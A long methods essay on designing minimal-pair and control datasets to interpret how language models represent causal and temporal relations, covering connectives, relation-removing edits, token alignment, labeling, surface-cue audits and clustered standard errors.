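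Other connectives are more ambiguous. In their survey *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality*, Cui, Jin and colleagues (2024) list "since" and "as" among the common causal connectives, but both can also mark time. "So" followed by "that" is ambiguous too. "The flood was so deep that the car floated" gives a cause and its result, while "Ann was so sure that the car had floated" does not. *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right* (2024) reports that every GPT and Llama 2 model tested scored below 20% when asked whether sentences of the second type were causal. Those models are old, but the ambiguity also matters for interpreting features, since a feature that responds to "so" could look like one for causation on any dataset without such counterexamples.

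### Active and passive verbs

A verb can make the causal direction explicit, as in "The strike caused the shortage," even though a shortage can also cause a strike. The passive, "The shortage was caused by the strike," reverses the order in which the events are mentioned but keeps the causal direction.

| Sentence | Mentioned first | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The strike caused the shortage. | strike | strike |
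| The shortage was caused by the strike. | shortage | strike |
| The shortage caused the strike. | shortage | shortage |
| The strike was caused by the shortage. | strike | shortage |

The passive always puts the effect first, so a unit that detects "was" or "by" can look like one that tracks whether the effect comes first. "The shortage resulted from the strike" puts the effect first with an active verb, and "The strike was responsible for the shortage" puts the cause first with "was". Adding both sentences and their reversed versions to the dataset makes it possible to tell the two kinds of unit apart.

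Verbs need nouns for their events, which limits the choice. "Ben's shout caused Ann's departure" is grammatical, but few people would write it.

### Separating cause from time

Swapping the cause and effect in any pair of events also swaps their order in time. Fully crossing causal direction with temporal order would require cases in which Ben shouted after Ann left and his shout caused her to leave, but no such cases exist.

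In "Ann left because Ben was going to shout", Ann's expectation of the shout made her leave, so the cause still came before the effect. Sentences like this are best left out of the dataset, because the event in the "because" clause, the shout, is neither the earlier event nor strictly the cause.

What does exist is a pair of events in a known order with no stated cause. Four sentences, all of which mention Ann first, are enough to estimate the two relations separately:

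| Sentence | Earlier event | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ann left, so Ben shouted. | Ann's leaving | Ann's leaving |
| Ann left before Ben shouted. | Ann's leaving | none |
| Ann left after Ben shouted. | Ben's shout | none |
| Ann left because Ben shouted. | Ben's shout | Ben's shout |

Comparing "because" with "after" holds time fixed and adds a cause. Comparing "after" with "before" changes the time and states no cause in either sentence. Writing a(so) for a unit's activation on the sentence with "so", and likewise for the others, gives three contrasts:

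time = ½ [a(before) − a(after)]

causal direction = ½ [(a(so) − a(before)) − (a(because) − a(after))]

causal claim = ½ [(a(so) − a(before)) + (a(because) − a(after))]

The "causal claim" contrast detects units that respond to any causal statement, regardless of which event is the cause. The simple swap, ½ [a(so) − a(because)], equals the time contrast plus the causal direction contrast, so it cannot separate the two on its own, as some hypothetical units show.

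| Unit | Simple swap | Time | Causal direction | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if Ann's leaving came first, −1 if Ben's shout did | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 if Ann's leaving is the stated cause, −1 if Ben's shout is, 0 if neither | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if the sentence states any cause, 0 otherwise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if the sentence contains "because", 0 otherwise | −½ | 0 | −½ | ½ |

Each connective appears only once here, so a unit that responds only to the words, rising on "so" and falling on "because", would match the second row. Repeating the four sentences with Ben's shout mentioned first identifies such a unit, because its sign stays the same while the sign of a unit that tracks causal direction flips.

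The comparison with "after" assumes that readers do not infer a cause, but they often do. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026) includes the item "The basement flooded after the heavy rains", and one of the possible answers is that the rain was the cause. Hardly anyone would read that sentence as only a remark about timing. The reversible pairs that are best for swapping are poorly suited to this comparison, because readers tend to infer a cause from "after" when one event could plausibly have caused the other. For example, "Ann left after Ben shouted" suggests that she left because he shouted. Invented names reduce the problem but have the drawbacks described above. Ratings of how strongly each "after" sentence suggests a cause would show how much of the problem remains.

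People are also more likely to name an earlier event as the cause of a later one if the text describes the earlier event as ongoing ("Ben was shouting") than as completed ("Ben shouted"). *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) tests whether language models show this effect found in human studies. All four sentences use the plain past tense, which keeps the effect from interfering.

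*ExpliCa* comes closest to this design among published datasets. It uses "so" and "then" for events in chronological order and "because" and "after" for the reverse, so each causal connective is paired with one that states only time. "Then" also makes it clearer than "before" would that both events happened. Models had to pick the connective that human raters found most acceptable for two given sentences. GPT-4o did best of the seven models, with an average accuracy of 0.72 across tasks in its best setting. Miliani and colleagues found that models often chose "so" where people preferred "then".

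They conclude that models confuse temporal relations with causal ones. That may be right, but the task only tests whether a model prefers "so" or "then", and both words fit many pairs of events. A model that prefers "so" may handle both words correctly and treat the first event as the cause of the second. Asking the model what a given sentence states would be a more direct test.

### Synthetic event orders

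An early experiment shows how badly order of mention can distort a result about causes. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024; a different group from the Joshi and colleagues cited earlier) invented 100 events with names such as "event12" and drew up a hidden graph of which caused which. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 (trained the existing model further) on statements that said which event happened first but never mentioned causes. The test used pairs in which X caused Y in the graph, and the model had to choose between "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and no causal relation. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

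One copy of the model saw only wordings that put the earlier event first, and another saw only wordings that put it second.

| Wording in training | Tested as "X causes Y" | Tested as "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

Both copies received the same information about time, and the two test wordings mean the same thing, so the four figures would be similar if the models had used either meaning. Instead, each model chose whichever option named the events in the order it had seen. The pattern was almost the same when phrases such as "X is related to Y" replaced the causal ones, and larger versions of Llama 2 did no better.

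The scoring may have made this more likely, because Joshi and colleagues compared options by the probability of the last event name given the words before it. A model trained on many repetitions of "event7 preceded event28" will tend to give "event28" a high probability after "event7", whatever verb comes between them. Even so, the 92.59% figure alone would have looked like good causal inference, and only the second wording showed that it was not.

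Ordinary text modestly supports this position rule. Joshi and colleagues took 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and cancer, and counted which came first when the cause and effect appeared close together in the Pile, a large collection of training text. The cause came first 60.77% of the time.

Putting even a tenth of the training statements in the other order weakened the rule. With the order fully mixed, the models made a different error, the post hoc fallacy, which is concluding that one event caused another because it came first. Every size of Llama 2 chose "X causes Y" more often than chance, and the larger models did so more often. When the only options were that X causes Y or that it does not, the smallest model chose the causal option 71.29% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

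That result is less clear than the first. In all these test pairs, X was a cause of Y in the hidden graph, so the same answer that was correct in the first experiment counted as an error here because the training text did not justify it. The researchers also built their training passages from causal chains, so linked events probably appeared together more often than unlinked ones, which would be some reason to suspect a link. A more convincing test would have used pairs with a fixed order in time but no link in the graph.

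Joshi and colleagues easily reduced the fallacy by adding explicit statements about some pairs, such as "event6 does not cause event8". The model then chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y" on pairs without such a statement.

### One premise, a cause and an effect

COPA, a 2011 test, gives a model a premise and two alternatives and asks which alternative is the premise's cause or which is its effect. The wrong alternative often has little to do with the premise, so a model can do well by picking the one closer in topic. Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, found that a system that only measured similarity of meaning scored 66.8%, close to the 69.5% scored by BERT, a widely used model at the time.

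They built BCOPA-CE to remove that shortcut. For each of 500 premises, they wrote a new event so that one alternative was a true cause and the other a true effect. For example, the premise "The accident was my fault" has the cause "I was absent-minded" and the effect "I felt guilty". Each premise appears twice, once with a question about its cause and once with a question about its effect, making 1,000 items. The two items form a minimal pair because only the question changes, and the right answer changes with it.

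On BCOPA-CE, a model that ignores whether the question asks for a cause or an effect gives the same answer to both questions about a premise and scores exactly 50%. BERT scored 51.5%. DeBERTa, a stronger model, fell from 91.6% on COPA to 72.3% on BCOPA-CE. If it never got both questions about a premise wrong, it got both right for about 45% of premises, which is more informative than the 72.3%.

In another test, Han and Wang randomly assigned "cause" or "effect" as the question for each original COPA item. Half the items then had the wrong question, and neither alternative answered it correctly. A model that used the question should do as well as before on the unchanged half and guess on the rest. DeBERTa, which had scored 91.6% on the original items, should therefore have scored ½ × 91.6 + ½ × 50 = 70.8%, but it scored 87.8%. If it kept its usual accuracy on the unchanged half, it must have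 picked the original answer on about 84% of the items with the wrong question.

DeBERTa could still learn the difference. When Han and Wang added a training penalty for preferring one alternative to the other under the reversed question, its score on BCOPA-CE rose to 86.3%. Earlier training data, designed to balance the words in right and wrong answers, had lowered the original score slightly, to 69.8%, because removing that surface cue left the model relying at least as much on another.

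The original test is now mostly too easy for newer models. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) reported near-perfect accuracy on COPA for the largest Llama 2 model, but noted that the items are online and could have been in the model's training data.

They also handle stated causes well in newer material. On *METER*'s questions about causal relations in a passage, Li and colleagues reported scores of 92.96% for GPT-5 and 93.50% for Gemini 3 Pro. One of the four wrong options was designed to reverse cause and effect, and the pairs had already passed the plausibility screen. Most of the remaining errors came from true but irrelevant details in the passage. But *METER* does not include a version of each passage with the relation reversed, so it cannot test whether a model's answer would change with the text.

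*CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which models must tell whether one statement explains another or is merely related to it. None of the 21 models tested scored above about 0.55 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Smaller models rejected too many explanations, and larger ones accepted too many. *CLEAR-3K* attributes the errors to the models' reliance on overlap in words and meaning between the two statements, a bias that BCOPA-CE also exposed in DeBERTa.

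## Removing the relation and keeping the events

A control that keeps the events but removes the causal relation should separate a feature that responds only to the events from one that responds to causal explanations in general. Swapping cause and effect cannot separate them. "Ann left because Ben shouted" and "Ben shouted because Ann left" both describe a quarrel and both give a causal explanation, so a feature for either is equally active on both sentences. On the control "Ann left and Ben shouted", only the quarrel feature should stay active.

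This reasoning fails if the relation survives the edit, as it often does. Wei and Knoeferle (2023), in *Causal inference*, review experiments in which people read pairs such as "Sharon took the aspirins. Her headache went away." When asked afterward whether aspirin relieves headaches, people answered faster than they did after reading sentences linked only in time. They had evidently inferred a causal link that no word in the pair states.

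A relation can therefore be stated, inferred or absent, and a control may fall into either of the last two groups.

| A feature that tracks | Stated | Inferred | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| the events or their topic | active | active | active |
| the relation, whether stated or not | active | active | silent |
| only stated relations, or only the word "because" | active | silent | silent |

A dataset needs some controls where readers still infer the relation and others where the relation is absent. With only the first kind, a relation feature looks like a topic feature because it is active in both sentences of every pair, and with only the second, it looks like a detector for "because". The dataset also needs sentences with other connectives to separate a stated relation from a particular word.

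A model may also miss a relation that people infer. Brubaker and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reasoned better about the relation between two clauses when the connective was present. If a feature does not activate on an inferred relation, the reason may therefore be that the model failed to infer it.

### Deleting the connective

*What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?* (Liu, Wan and Strube, 2024) provides the most direct evidence of what deletion does. They deleted the connective from 100 random examples in the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of news articles labeled for how clauses and sentences relate. Two trained students then labeled the shortened examples, choosing from 11 relations or "no relation". Their agreement was 0.73 by Cohen's kappa.

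In 37 of the 100 examples, the new label differed from the original, a change that Liu and colleagues call label shift. It took three forms:

| After deletion | Examples |
|---|---|
| same relation as before | 63 |
| original relation still possible, along with another | 19 |
| a different relation | 15 |
| no relation | 3 |

Deletion therefore removed the relation altogether in only 3 cases out of 100.

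In one of the ambiguous examples, officers decided to sell a business "after" Japanese competitors had taken most of the market. Without that word, either "after" or "because" would fit. In another example, a bank's stock plummeted and "then" its management recommended suspending dividends. Without "then", Liu and colleagues read the suspension as the reason for the fall, so the deletion added a causal link and reversed the order of the two events.

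Agreement on the original labels was 0.945, but relations are harder to label without a connective, so some of the 37 changes may be ordinary disagreement between annotators. Only 16 of the examples came from the group of relations that includes causes, so the rate for "because" could be quite different.

Even so, the figures show how misleading an unchecked control can be. Suppose a feature has activation 1 whenever a text conveys its original relation and 0 otherwise. In a dataset like this sample, deleting the connectives would lower the feature's average activation by only 0.18 to 0.37, depending on its activation on the ambiguous examples. The feature would then seem to respond mostly to topic, even though it tracks the relation perfectly.

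Liu and colleagues also looked for label shift across the whole treebank. They trained a classifier to predict the relation from the two clauses without a connective, then compared its predictions with and without the connective. Predictions differed for about 30% of explicit examples, which originally had a connective, and about 5% of implicit examples, where the writer had used none and annotators had supplied a suitable one. When the classifier was built on four other language models, the figures were 29 to 41% for explicit examples and 4 to 6% for implicit ones.

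This is weaker evidence about readers than the students' labels are. The classifier had learned the original labels from text without connectives, so a changed prediction shows that the connective affects the classifier's prediction, but a person might still infer the same relation without it.

The same classifier provides a graded measure of shift:

s = cosine similarity between the classifier's internal representations of the example with and without its connective

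A value near 1 suggests that deletion changes little. About 33% of explicit examples in the older version of the treebank and 29.6% in the newer one scored below 0.5. To check the measure, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on only the examples with at least average similarity for their relation. It scored higher on naturally implicit relations than a classifier trained on a random sample of the same size, by about five points of F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) in the older version and four in the newer.

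They then correlated s with four properties of the examples:

| Property | Correlation with s, older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| connective is a conjunction and not an adverb | −0.39 | −0.32 |
| both clauses are in one sentence | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| longer text | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| connective has several meanings | −0.10 | −0.04 |

Deleting an adverb such as "however" leaves two complete sentences that usually still contrast. Deleting a conjunction breaks the grammar and can leave the relation unclear. Causal minimal pairs tend to be short single sentences joined by the conjunction "because", which makes them unfavorable on all three of the strongest factors. However, some of the low similarity may just reflect the broken grammar.

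A dataset builder can use the score s to find sentences that deletion has changed, but not to confirm that a sentence is a valid control, because a low score can mean that the sentence expresses a new relation, an ambiguous one or none.

### Five edits to one sentence

Deletion is only one of the options. Here are five edits to "Ann left because Ben shouted".

| Edit | Result | What it holds fixed | What else it changes |
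|---|---|---|---|
| deletion | Ann left Ben shouted. | both events, order of mention | length, later positions, grammar |
| "and" | Ann left and Ben shouted. | both events, order of mention, number of words | may suggest the opposite direction |
| another relation | Ann left although Ben shouted. | both events, order of mention, number of words | states a new relation |
| separate sentences | Ann left. Ben shouted. | both events, order of mention | sentence boundary |
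| unrelated events | Ann left and prices rose. | first event, number of words | second event, topic |

The activations at "Ann left" are the same in all five results and in the original, because the edit comes later. Deleting "because" makes the model read "Ann left Ben", which describes a breakup, and moves every later word one position earlier. Putting a semicolon in its place would fix the grammar, but the edit would then be a replacement. Replacing "because" with one other word keeps the positions aligned only if both words have the same number of tokens.

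Readers may still infer a causal link when "and" replaces a causal connective. In *Form and function*, Rohde, Tyler and Carlson (2017) asked 37 people to rate the causal link between two events on a scale from 1 to 5. In one sentence, a professor noted that a student teacher did not look confident "and" the students were poorly behaved. Such sentences averaged 3.21, compared with 4.70 for other sentences with "because" and 2.55 for ones with "despite" or "unrelated to". The "and" ratings were about 30% of the way from the non-causal ratings to the causal ones, even though the researchers had avoided events with an obvious causal link.

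Repeating "that" after "and" makes the sentence read more like a list, but it lowered the average rating only to 3.08. Two of three similar rating studies by the same researchers did not find this drop.

People also readily take "and" to mean "and then", so changing "Ann left because Ben shouted" to "Ann left and Ben shouted" can easily reverse the relation, making Ann's leaving the cause of Ben's shout. The same edit to "Ben shouted, so Ann left" gives "Ben shouted and Ann left", which keeps the original direction. Suppose a unit's activation is +1 when Ann's leaving is the cause and −1 when Ben's shout is. If the activation matches these readings, it is +1 on the first control and −1 on the second. The average is 0, as if the edit had removed the relation from both.

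Knowledge of the events can override this tendency. Rohde and colleagues showed people sentences in which a witness said that a policeman pulled Clive over and Clive ran a red light. In 67% of responses, people accepted that the second event could have caused the first. A dataset builder therefore cannot assume that people always read events joined by "and" as happening in the order mentioned, either. Including each event pair in both orders at least makes any such tendency visible.

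Replacing "because" with a connective for another relation gives the model a specific alternative relation rather than a neutral baseline. "Although" still assumes a causal link, as Wei and Knoeferle point out, and signals that the expected result did not follow. "Ann left although Ben shouted" suggests that Ben's shouting was expected to make her stay. With "after", readers may infer a causal link themselves, as in the earlier example of the flooded basement. These sentences can test whether a feature distinguishes one relation from another, but not how it behaves when no relation is present.

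Putting two events in separate sentences rarely removes the relation between them in ordinary text. In *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual*, Webber, Prasad and colleagues count about 21,000 labeled pairs of neighboring sentences with no connective or equivalent phrase, excluding questions paired with their answers. Annotators inferred a relation, causal or otherwise, in 74% of these pairs. In another 25%, the second sentence only said more about a person or thing in the first, and just over 1% (283 pairs) had no relation. News writers put sentences together for a reason, so the share with no relation would probably be higher for sentences that a dataset builder assembled.

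Using unrelated events removes the relation most reliably, but it gives up the control's main advantage, which is keeping the events the same. If a feature stops activating on "Ann left and prices rose", it may have been responding to the shout in the original sentence, or to how closely the two events were related in topic, rather than to the relation.

Matching the topic reduces that second problem. In *Establishing Causal Coherence across Sentences*, Kuperberg, Paczynski and Ditman wrote three-sentence stories whose endings were strongly, moderately or not at all causally related to what came before. They matched the three groups on a statistical measure of how often the words occur together. Words in the unrelated stories still produced a larger N400, a brain response that grows when a word is hard to fit into its context, so readers were sensitive to something beyond the association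 between words.

Wei and Knoeferle describe a similar series in which the ending stays the same. A boy named Joey is punched by his brother, falls off his bike, or goes to a neighbor's house to play, and the next day he is covered in bruises. People read the ending fastest after the punches and slowest after the visit. The visit is a weak control because a reader can imagine that the boys played rough.

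The setting can also make two events unrelated without changing either of them:

- Ann was in Oslo and Ben was in Oslo. Ann left and Ben shouted.
- Ann was in Lima and Ben was in Oslo. Ann left and Ben shouted.

The last sentence is the same in both texts, but a causal reading is much less likely in the second. Comparing activations on that sentence contrasts an inferred relation with an absent one while keeping the events, the connective and the length fixed. The test also needs versions of the pair with other cities and settings. Without them, a feature that responds to "Lima" or to any mismatch between places could pass.

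### Deletion against replacement

Deletion and replacement can give a model different scores even when both edits are meant to test the same thing. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) compares them in a grammar benchmark scored like BLiMP. The benchmark tests words such as "ever" and "anymore", which normally need a negative word or a similar expression elsewhere in the sentence. Some pairs delete that expression, changing "did not seem to matter anymore" to "did seem to matter anymore". Others replace it, changing "hardly ever" to "easily ever".

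| Models | Accuracy with replacement | Accuracy with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 multilingual models, average | 93.1% | 90.8% |
| 5-gram models, which use only the four preceding words | 71.6% | 60.0% |
| Goldfish models trained on about 100 MB of text | 73.3% | 76.3% |

Deletion makes the ungrammatical sentence shorter, which could raise its probability and make the pair harder. Twelve of the 14 neural models scored lower on deletion pairs than on replacement pairs, by up to six percentage points. Güven and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the difference in length does not distort their results for these models. The comparison cannot show whether length affected the scores, because the 939 replacement pairs and 1,835 deletion pairs came from different sentences. Applying both edits to each sentence would remove that difference.

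Replacement can also add a fault. An early version of the benchmark changed "without saying anything" to "with saying anything", which is ungrammatical because of "with saying", not because "anything" lacks a negative word. Similarly, a feature might fail to activate on "Ann left although Ben shouted" because the sentence is odd. The benchmark's edits concern negation, so the size of the differences need not carry over to causal connectives. They are still a good reason to report results for each edit separately.

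### Labeling what remains

Annotators should label each control from the edited text without seeing the original, because the edit itself is not evidence that the relation is gone. They could follow a simple procedure based on prompts in *DiscoTrack* (2025), a multilingual test of how models follow relations in text. One prompt asks for any explicit connectives. Another asks which connective would fit between two pieces of text and allows the answer "no implicit connective".

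For causal controls, the questions need a small change because "and" is itself a connective. Labelers can say whether any wording states that one event caused the other. If none does, they can say whether "because", "so" or neither would express what they understood. Choosing "because" or "so" shows that they inferred a causal relation and in which direction, while choosing neither means the causal relation is absent, although a temporal one may remain.

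For sentences with "and", labelers can also swap the two clauses and check whether the meaning changes. If they read "Ann left and Ben shouted" as meaning the same as "Ben shouted and Ann left", they have inferred neither a cause nor an order. This test is especially useful for temporal controls. The events with the alarm and the lights must happen in some order, but a control sentence only has to avoid implying which.

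Researchers should not count a sentence as lacking the relation when labelers disagree about it, because it may still convey the relation. They can also use sentences that labelers agree lack it as neutral text into which they inject a feature to see what it does.

Researchers should report a feature's activity separately for inferred and absent relations. Suppose a feature averages 1.0 on stated relations, 0.8 on inferred ones and 0.1 on absent ones. A control set with equal numbers of inferred and absent examples would average 0.45, which could suggest that the feature responds partly to the topic. The separate averages show that its activity depends mainly on whether readers understand the events as related.

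## Writing the pairs and auditing them

Work on a dataset starts with a list of event pairs. Edits involving "before" and "after" need momentary events with no usual order, and edits involving "because" need events that could each cause the other. Differences in how common or how long the words are also matter, because they can later be mistaken for differences in the relation.

Differences in word frequency are easy to overlook. Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, gave some words in a small language model starting values computed from pictures, then tested the trained model on pairs such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green". Accuracy rose by about 0.03 on pairs whose nouns both had picture-based values and by about 0.01 on the rest. But the nouns with picture-based values were also more common. The two highest frequency bands contained 726 pairs from the first group and only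 3 from the second. After Bylinina weighted both groups to the same frequencies, the gains were 0.012 and 0.010. She could make this correction only because the dataset listed how often each noun occurred in the training text.

In a crossed set, each event takes both roles, so word frequency cannot predict the relation. But word frequency becomes a problem when someone compares groups of event pairs, such as physical causes with social ones.

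### Templates, editing and generation

Templates are the easiest way to fill every cell of a crossed design. For CausalGym, Arora and colleagues built 29 tasks from grammar tests with fewer than 50 items each. They kept the two grammatical versions of each item, cut the sentences into regions, and recombined the regions to produce many more pairs, removing by hand any options that sounded doubtful. Recombining regions is riskier for events than for grammar because it can produce sentences that are grammatical but odd, such as "The kettle failed" and "The lights boiled", so it is safer to recombine whole events.

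Expert editing starts from real sentences, so the text is more varied. Gardner and colleagues report that each edit took one to three minutes for most of their datasets, and 10 to 15 minutes for sentence parsing. They recommend that editors not look at a model's answers while they work, because the edits would drift toward that model's particular mistakes. Edited sets tend to have gaps, because few real sentences allow all eight before-and-after versions.

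Language models can now write most of the sentences, but people still need to check them. The *BLiMP-RO* team prompted Claude Opus 5.5 for 6,000 Romanian pairs and kept 5,942 after native speakers judged them. Hand-written pairs also had faults. The team later dropped 20 of the 528 items it first showed to participants, either for flaws or for lack of a consistent answer.

Generated pairs may be easier for some models. Four pretrained models scored 82 to 92% on the hand-written Romanian pairs and 90 to 95% on the generated ones, and each did better on the generated set. Small models trained from scratch on 10 million words of video captions showed no such gain. The generated sentences may resemble the text large models were trained on, or they could be easier in ways that help only the stronger models. Either way, scores on the two kinds of pairs are worth reporting separately.

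A second language model can filter the items. Bylinina had one model write the sentences and another judge them four times, and kept only items that the judge got right every time. Of 8,000 sampled noun pairs, 3,708 passed all the checks. This kind of filtering makes the dataset depend on the judge's plausibility judgments, which is a particular concern if the model under study belongs to the same family as the judge.

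A program can also make pairs by editing existing text, which is how Güven and colleagues built their benchmark of negative expressions. For 17 languages, reviewers checked samples containing the pairs that models got right most confidently, the pairs they got wrong most confidently, and some random ones. In 9.6% of judgments overall, and 30% of those for English, the reviewers found that the pair lacked the intended contrast. Two thirds of a full sample came from the two high-confidence groups, so these percentages are not error rates for the whole benchmark, but those groups are a good place to look for faults. Most of the faults came from the source sentences, which were already odd or contained idioms that the edit broke.

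For relations, a reasonable plan is to use templates for the crossed sets and edited natural sentences for a separate test.

### Choosing what the second sentence changes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, supply several altered versions of each prompt. In one prompt, Nick and John visit a car dealership together, and the text breaks off after "Nick offered a nail to". The right continuation is "John". Five of the versions differ as follows:

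| Edit | Names at the start | Who offers | Answer | Answer's place at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Nick and John | Nick | John | second |
| swap the first two names | John and Nick | Nick | John | first |
| change who offers | Nick and John | John | Nick | first |
| both edits | John and Nick | John | Nick | second |
| a third person offers | Nick and John | Bob | none | none |

The first four rows cross the answer's name with its position, so they can distinguish a component that tracks only the name from one that tracks only the position. Swapping the first two names acts like a relation-preserving edit, and changing who offers acts like a relation-reversing one. The version with Bob resembles a relation-removed control.

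Mueller and colleagues point out that the altered input largely defines the task. If the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes telling the right name from a random one. Similarly, replacing "the lights failed" with "the kettle boiled" mainly tests whether a component carries information about which events the text mentions.

An experiment sometimes has to change two properties together to separate their effects. For example, suppose the answer to a multiple-choice question is D, the fourth option. In an altered version, the right answer moves to third place and the option letters become E, Z, F and L, so the answer is F. After patching from the altered version into the original, the model should choose C if patching carries over the answer's place, or F if it carries over the letter. If both versions used the original letters, the prediction would be C in either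 case.

### Lining up the tokens

Patching usually copies an activation from one position to the same position in another sentence, so corresponding words should be at the same position in both. Suppose one event takes three tokens and the other takes four. With "before" in the middle, the connective is the fourth token in one order and the fifth in the other. Both sentences have eight tokens, so comparing total lengths wouldn't reveal the mismatch. The two events need the same number of tokens, and ideally their nouns should be the same length as each other, and so should their verbs.

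Token counts have to be checked with the tested model's own tokenizer. Mueller and colleagues checked that every name in their prompts was a single token in all the models they tested. Llama and GPT-2 also treated a numerical answer as one token, but Qwen and Gemma split it into digits. Words should be checked in their position in the sentence, since many tokenizers give "Before" at the start a different token from "before" in the middle. Swapping nouns can also leave the wrong article, so Bylinina had to correct "a" and "an" after each swap. Otherwise, a model could score the altered sentence lower on grammar alone. Using "the" throughout avoids the problem.

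A strict length rule favors short, common words. The alternative is to align regions of text instead of token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a schema that assigns each stretch of text a role, so "war" in one sentence can correspond to "Black Plague" in another. Arora and colleagues align each region at its last token, the first point where a left-to-right model has processed the whole region.

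Aligned regions can still have different text before them. By the end of the main clause, the model has already processed the clause about the lights in "Before the lights failed, the alarm rang", but not in "The alarm rang before the lights failed". Adding the same question after every version, such as "Which happened first?", lets researchers compare the versions at a point where the model has processed the whole sentence.

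### Checking the labels and the model's answers

The blind labeling recommended for relation-removed controls should cover every finished sentence, and the labelers should not be the people who wrote the pairs. Labelers also need a way to reject an item. In *BLiMP-RO*'s check of the generated pairs, annotators could mark both sentences or neither as correct, and a forced choice between the two would have hidden such pairs.

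Gardner and colleagues also compared people's accuracy on the original and edited items, using people who had not written the edits. Accuracy barely changed for film reviews (94.3% before editing and 93.9% after), but fell from 95.2% to 88.4% on questions about what pronouns and other expressions refer to. With a drop that large, some of a model's errors on the edited items may come from harder text or doubtful labels.

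The next decision is whether to keep items the model answers wrongly. To test whether features match a proposed concept, Mueller and colleagues dropped every example on which the model failed either the original prompt or an altered version. Results from such a dataset describe how the model represents the relation when it answers correctly. Keeping all items supports a broader claim about how the model processes these sentences, but the model may not represent the relation correctly in some of them.

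Filtering one sentence at a time can confound a crossed design. A model that always answers that the event mentioned first happened first is right on four of the eight alarm sentences (1, 2, 7 and 8). In those four, order of mention always matches the direction of the relation, so after filtering, a feature for order of mention can't be distinguished from one for the relation. Keeping or dropping all eight sentences together is better, but it discards many event pairs. A model with 90% accuracy and independent errors would get all eight right for only 43% of them.

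The scoring rule affects which items a filter keeps. On the prompts about Nick and John, Llama-3.1 8B gave the right name 71% of the time when it could produce any word, but 100% of the time when scoring compared only the probabilities of the two names. A filter based on free answers would have discarded many items on which the model assigned the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

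### Auditing for surface cues

An audit measures how well a simple classifier can predict the label without understanding the sentence. At a minimum, it should include a classifier given only which words occur, one given only which event comes first, and one given short word sequences.

The first two can do no better than chance at identifying which event happened first in the eight alarm sentences. Short word sequences can do better, because a phrase such as "before the lights" determines the answer within one event pair. A classifier trained on the first four sentences would therefore score 100% on the other four if it ignored capital letters.

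The test set should therefore hold out whole event pairs. On new events, a classifier that has learned such phrases falls back to 50%.

That is still not enough if the label is whether the sentence mentions the events in chronological order. The connective and its position determine this label for any event pair. If capitalization is kept, the connective alone is enough, because a capital letter shows that it starts the sentence. A test for chronological order therefore also needs connectives and constructions that were absent from training, such as "once" or a separate sentence with "earlier".

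The two example benchmarks differ in how much they hold out. Arora and colleagues trained on 400 pairs per task and tested on 100 others, but both sets came from the same template. Mueller and colleagues divided their templates, names, objects and places into separate groups before generating the Nick and John prompts, so no template or name appears in more than one split.

A feature that fails on a held-out construction may still be more than a word detector, because the model may use different mechanisms for different wordings. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that reproduce its behavior on a task, across 136 pairs of task variants that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86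 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

Good results on a mixed dataset don't show that the model uses a single mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic with a task about which object is in which box, a single circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task, where 1 matches the full model. The circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the box task. Researchers using a relation dataset should therefore report results for each connective and construction, as well as the average.

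The audit has to cover each part of a dataset because published baselines can vary widely between parts. A model that used only the four preceding words scored 52.8% on Güven and colleagues' Czech pairs, close to chance, and 89.5% on their Finnish ones. For temporal relations, the position rule that Brubaker and colleagues calculated for their own test is an equally useful baseline.

Another easy check is to run the test on an untrained model. Such a model has learned nothing about the task, so a score away from chance must come from the items or the scoring. Bylinina's untrained models scored 49 to 51% on the noun-swap pairs, which is about chance. On an object-tracking test, untrained models scored about 42%, far above the nominal chance level, because the scoring favored answers of certain lengths and frequencies.

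A method that searches for a feature needs its own control. Arora and colleagues tested distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the activations so that swapping it between two sentences changes the predicted next word. In the largest model they tested, its average effect was 9.95 in log odds, against 3.42 for a direction taken from a probe. They then replaced the correct next words with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give" and subtracted each method's effect on those words. After this correction, distributed alignment search scored 2.48 and the probe direction scored 3.79. Much of the search method's advantage had therefore come from its ability to fit arbitrary labels.

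### How many event pairs are enough

Because sentences about the same event pair are not independent, the usual standard error is too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for this situation, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) restates the one for clustered items:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here SE₀ is the usual standard error, n is the number of sentences, sᵢ is the score on sentence i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different sentences about the same events. With eight sentences per event pair and a correlation of ρ between their scores, SE² is approximately SE₀² × (1 + 7ρ).

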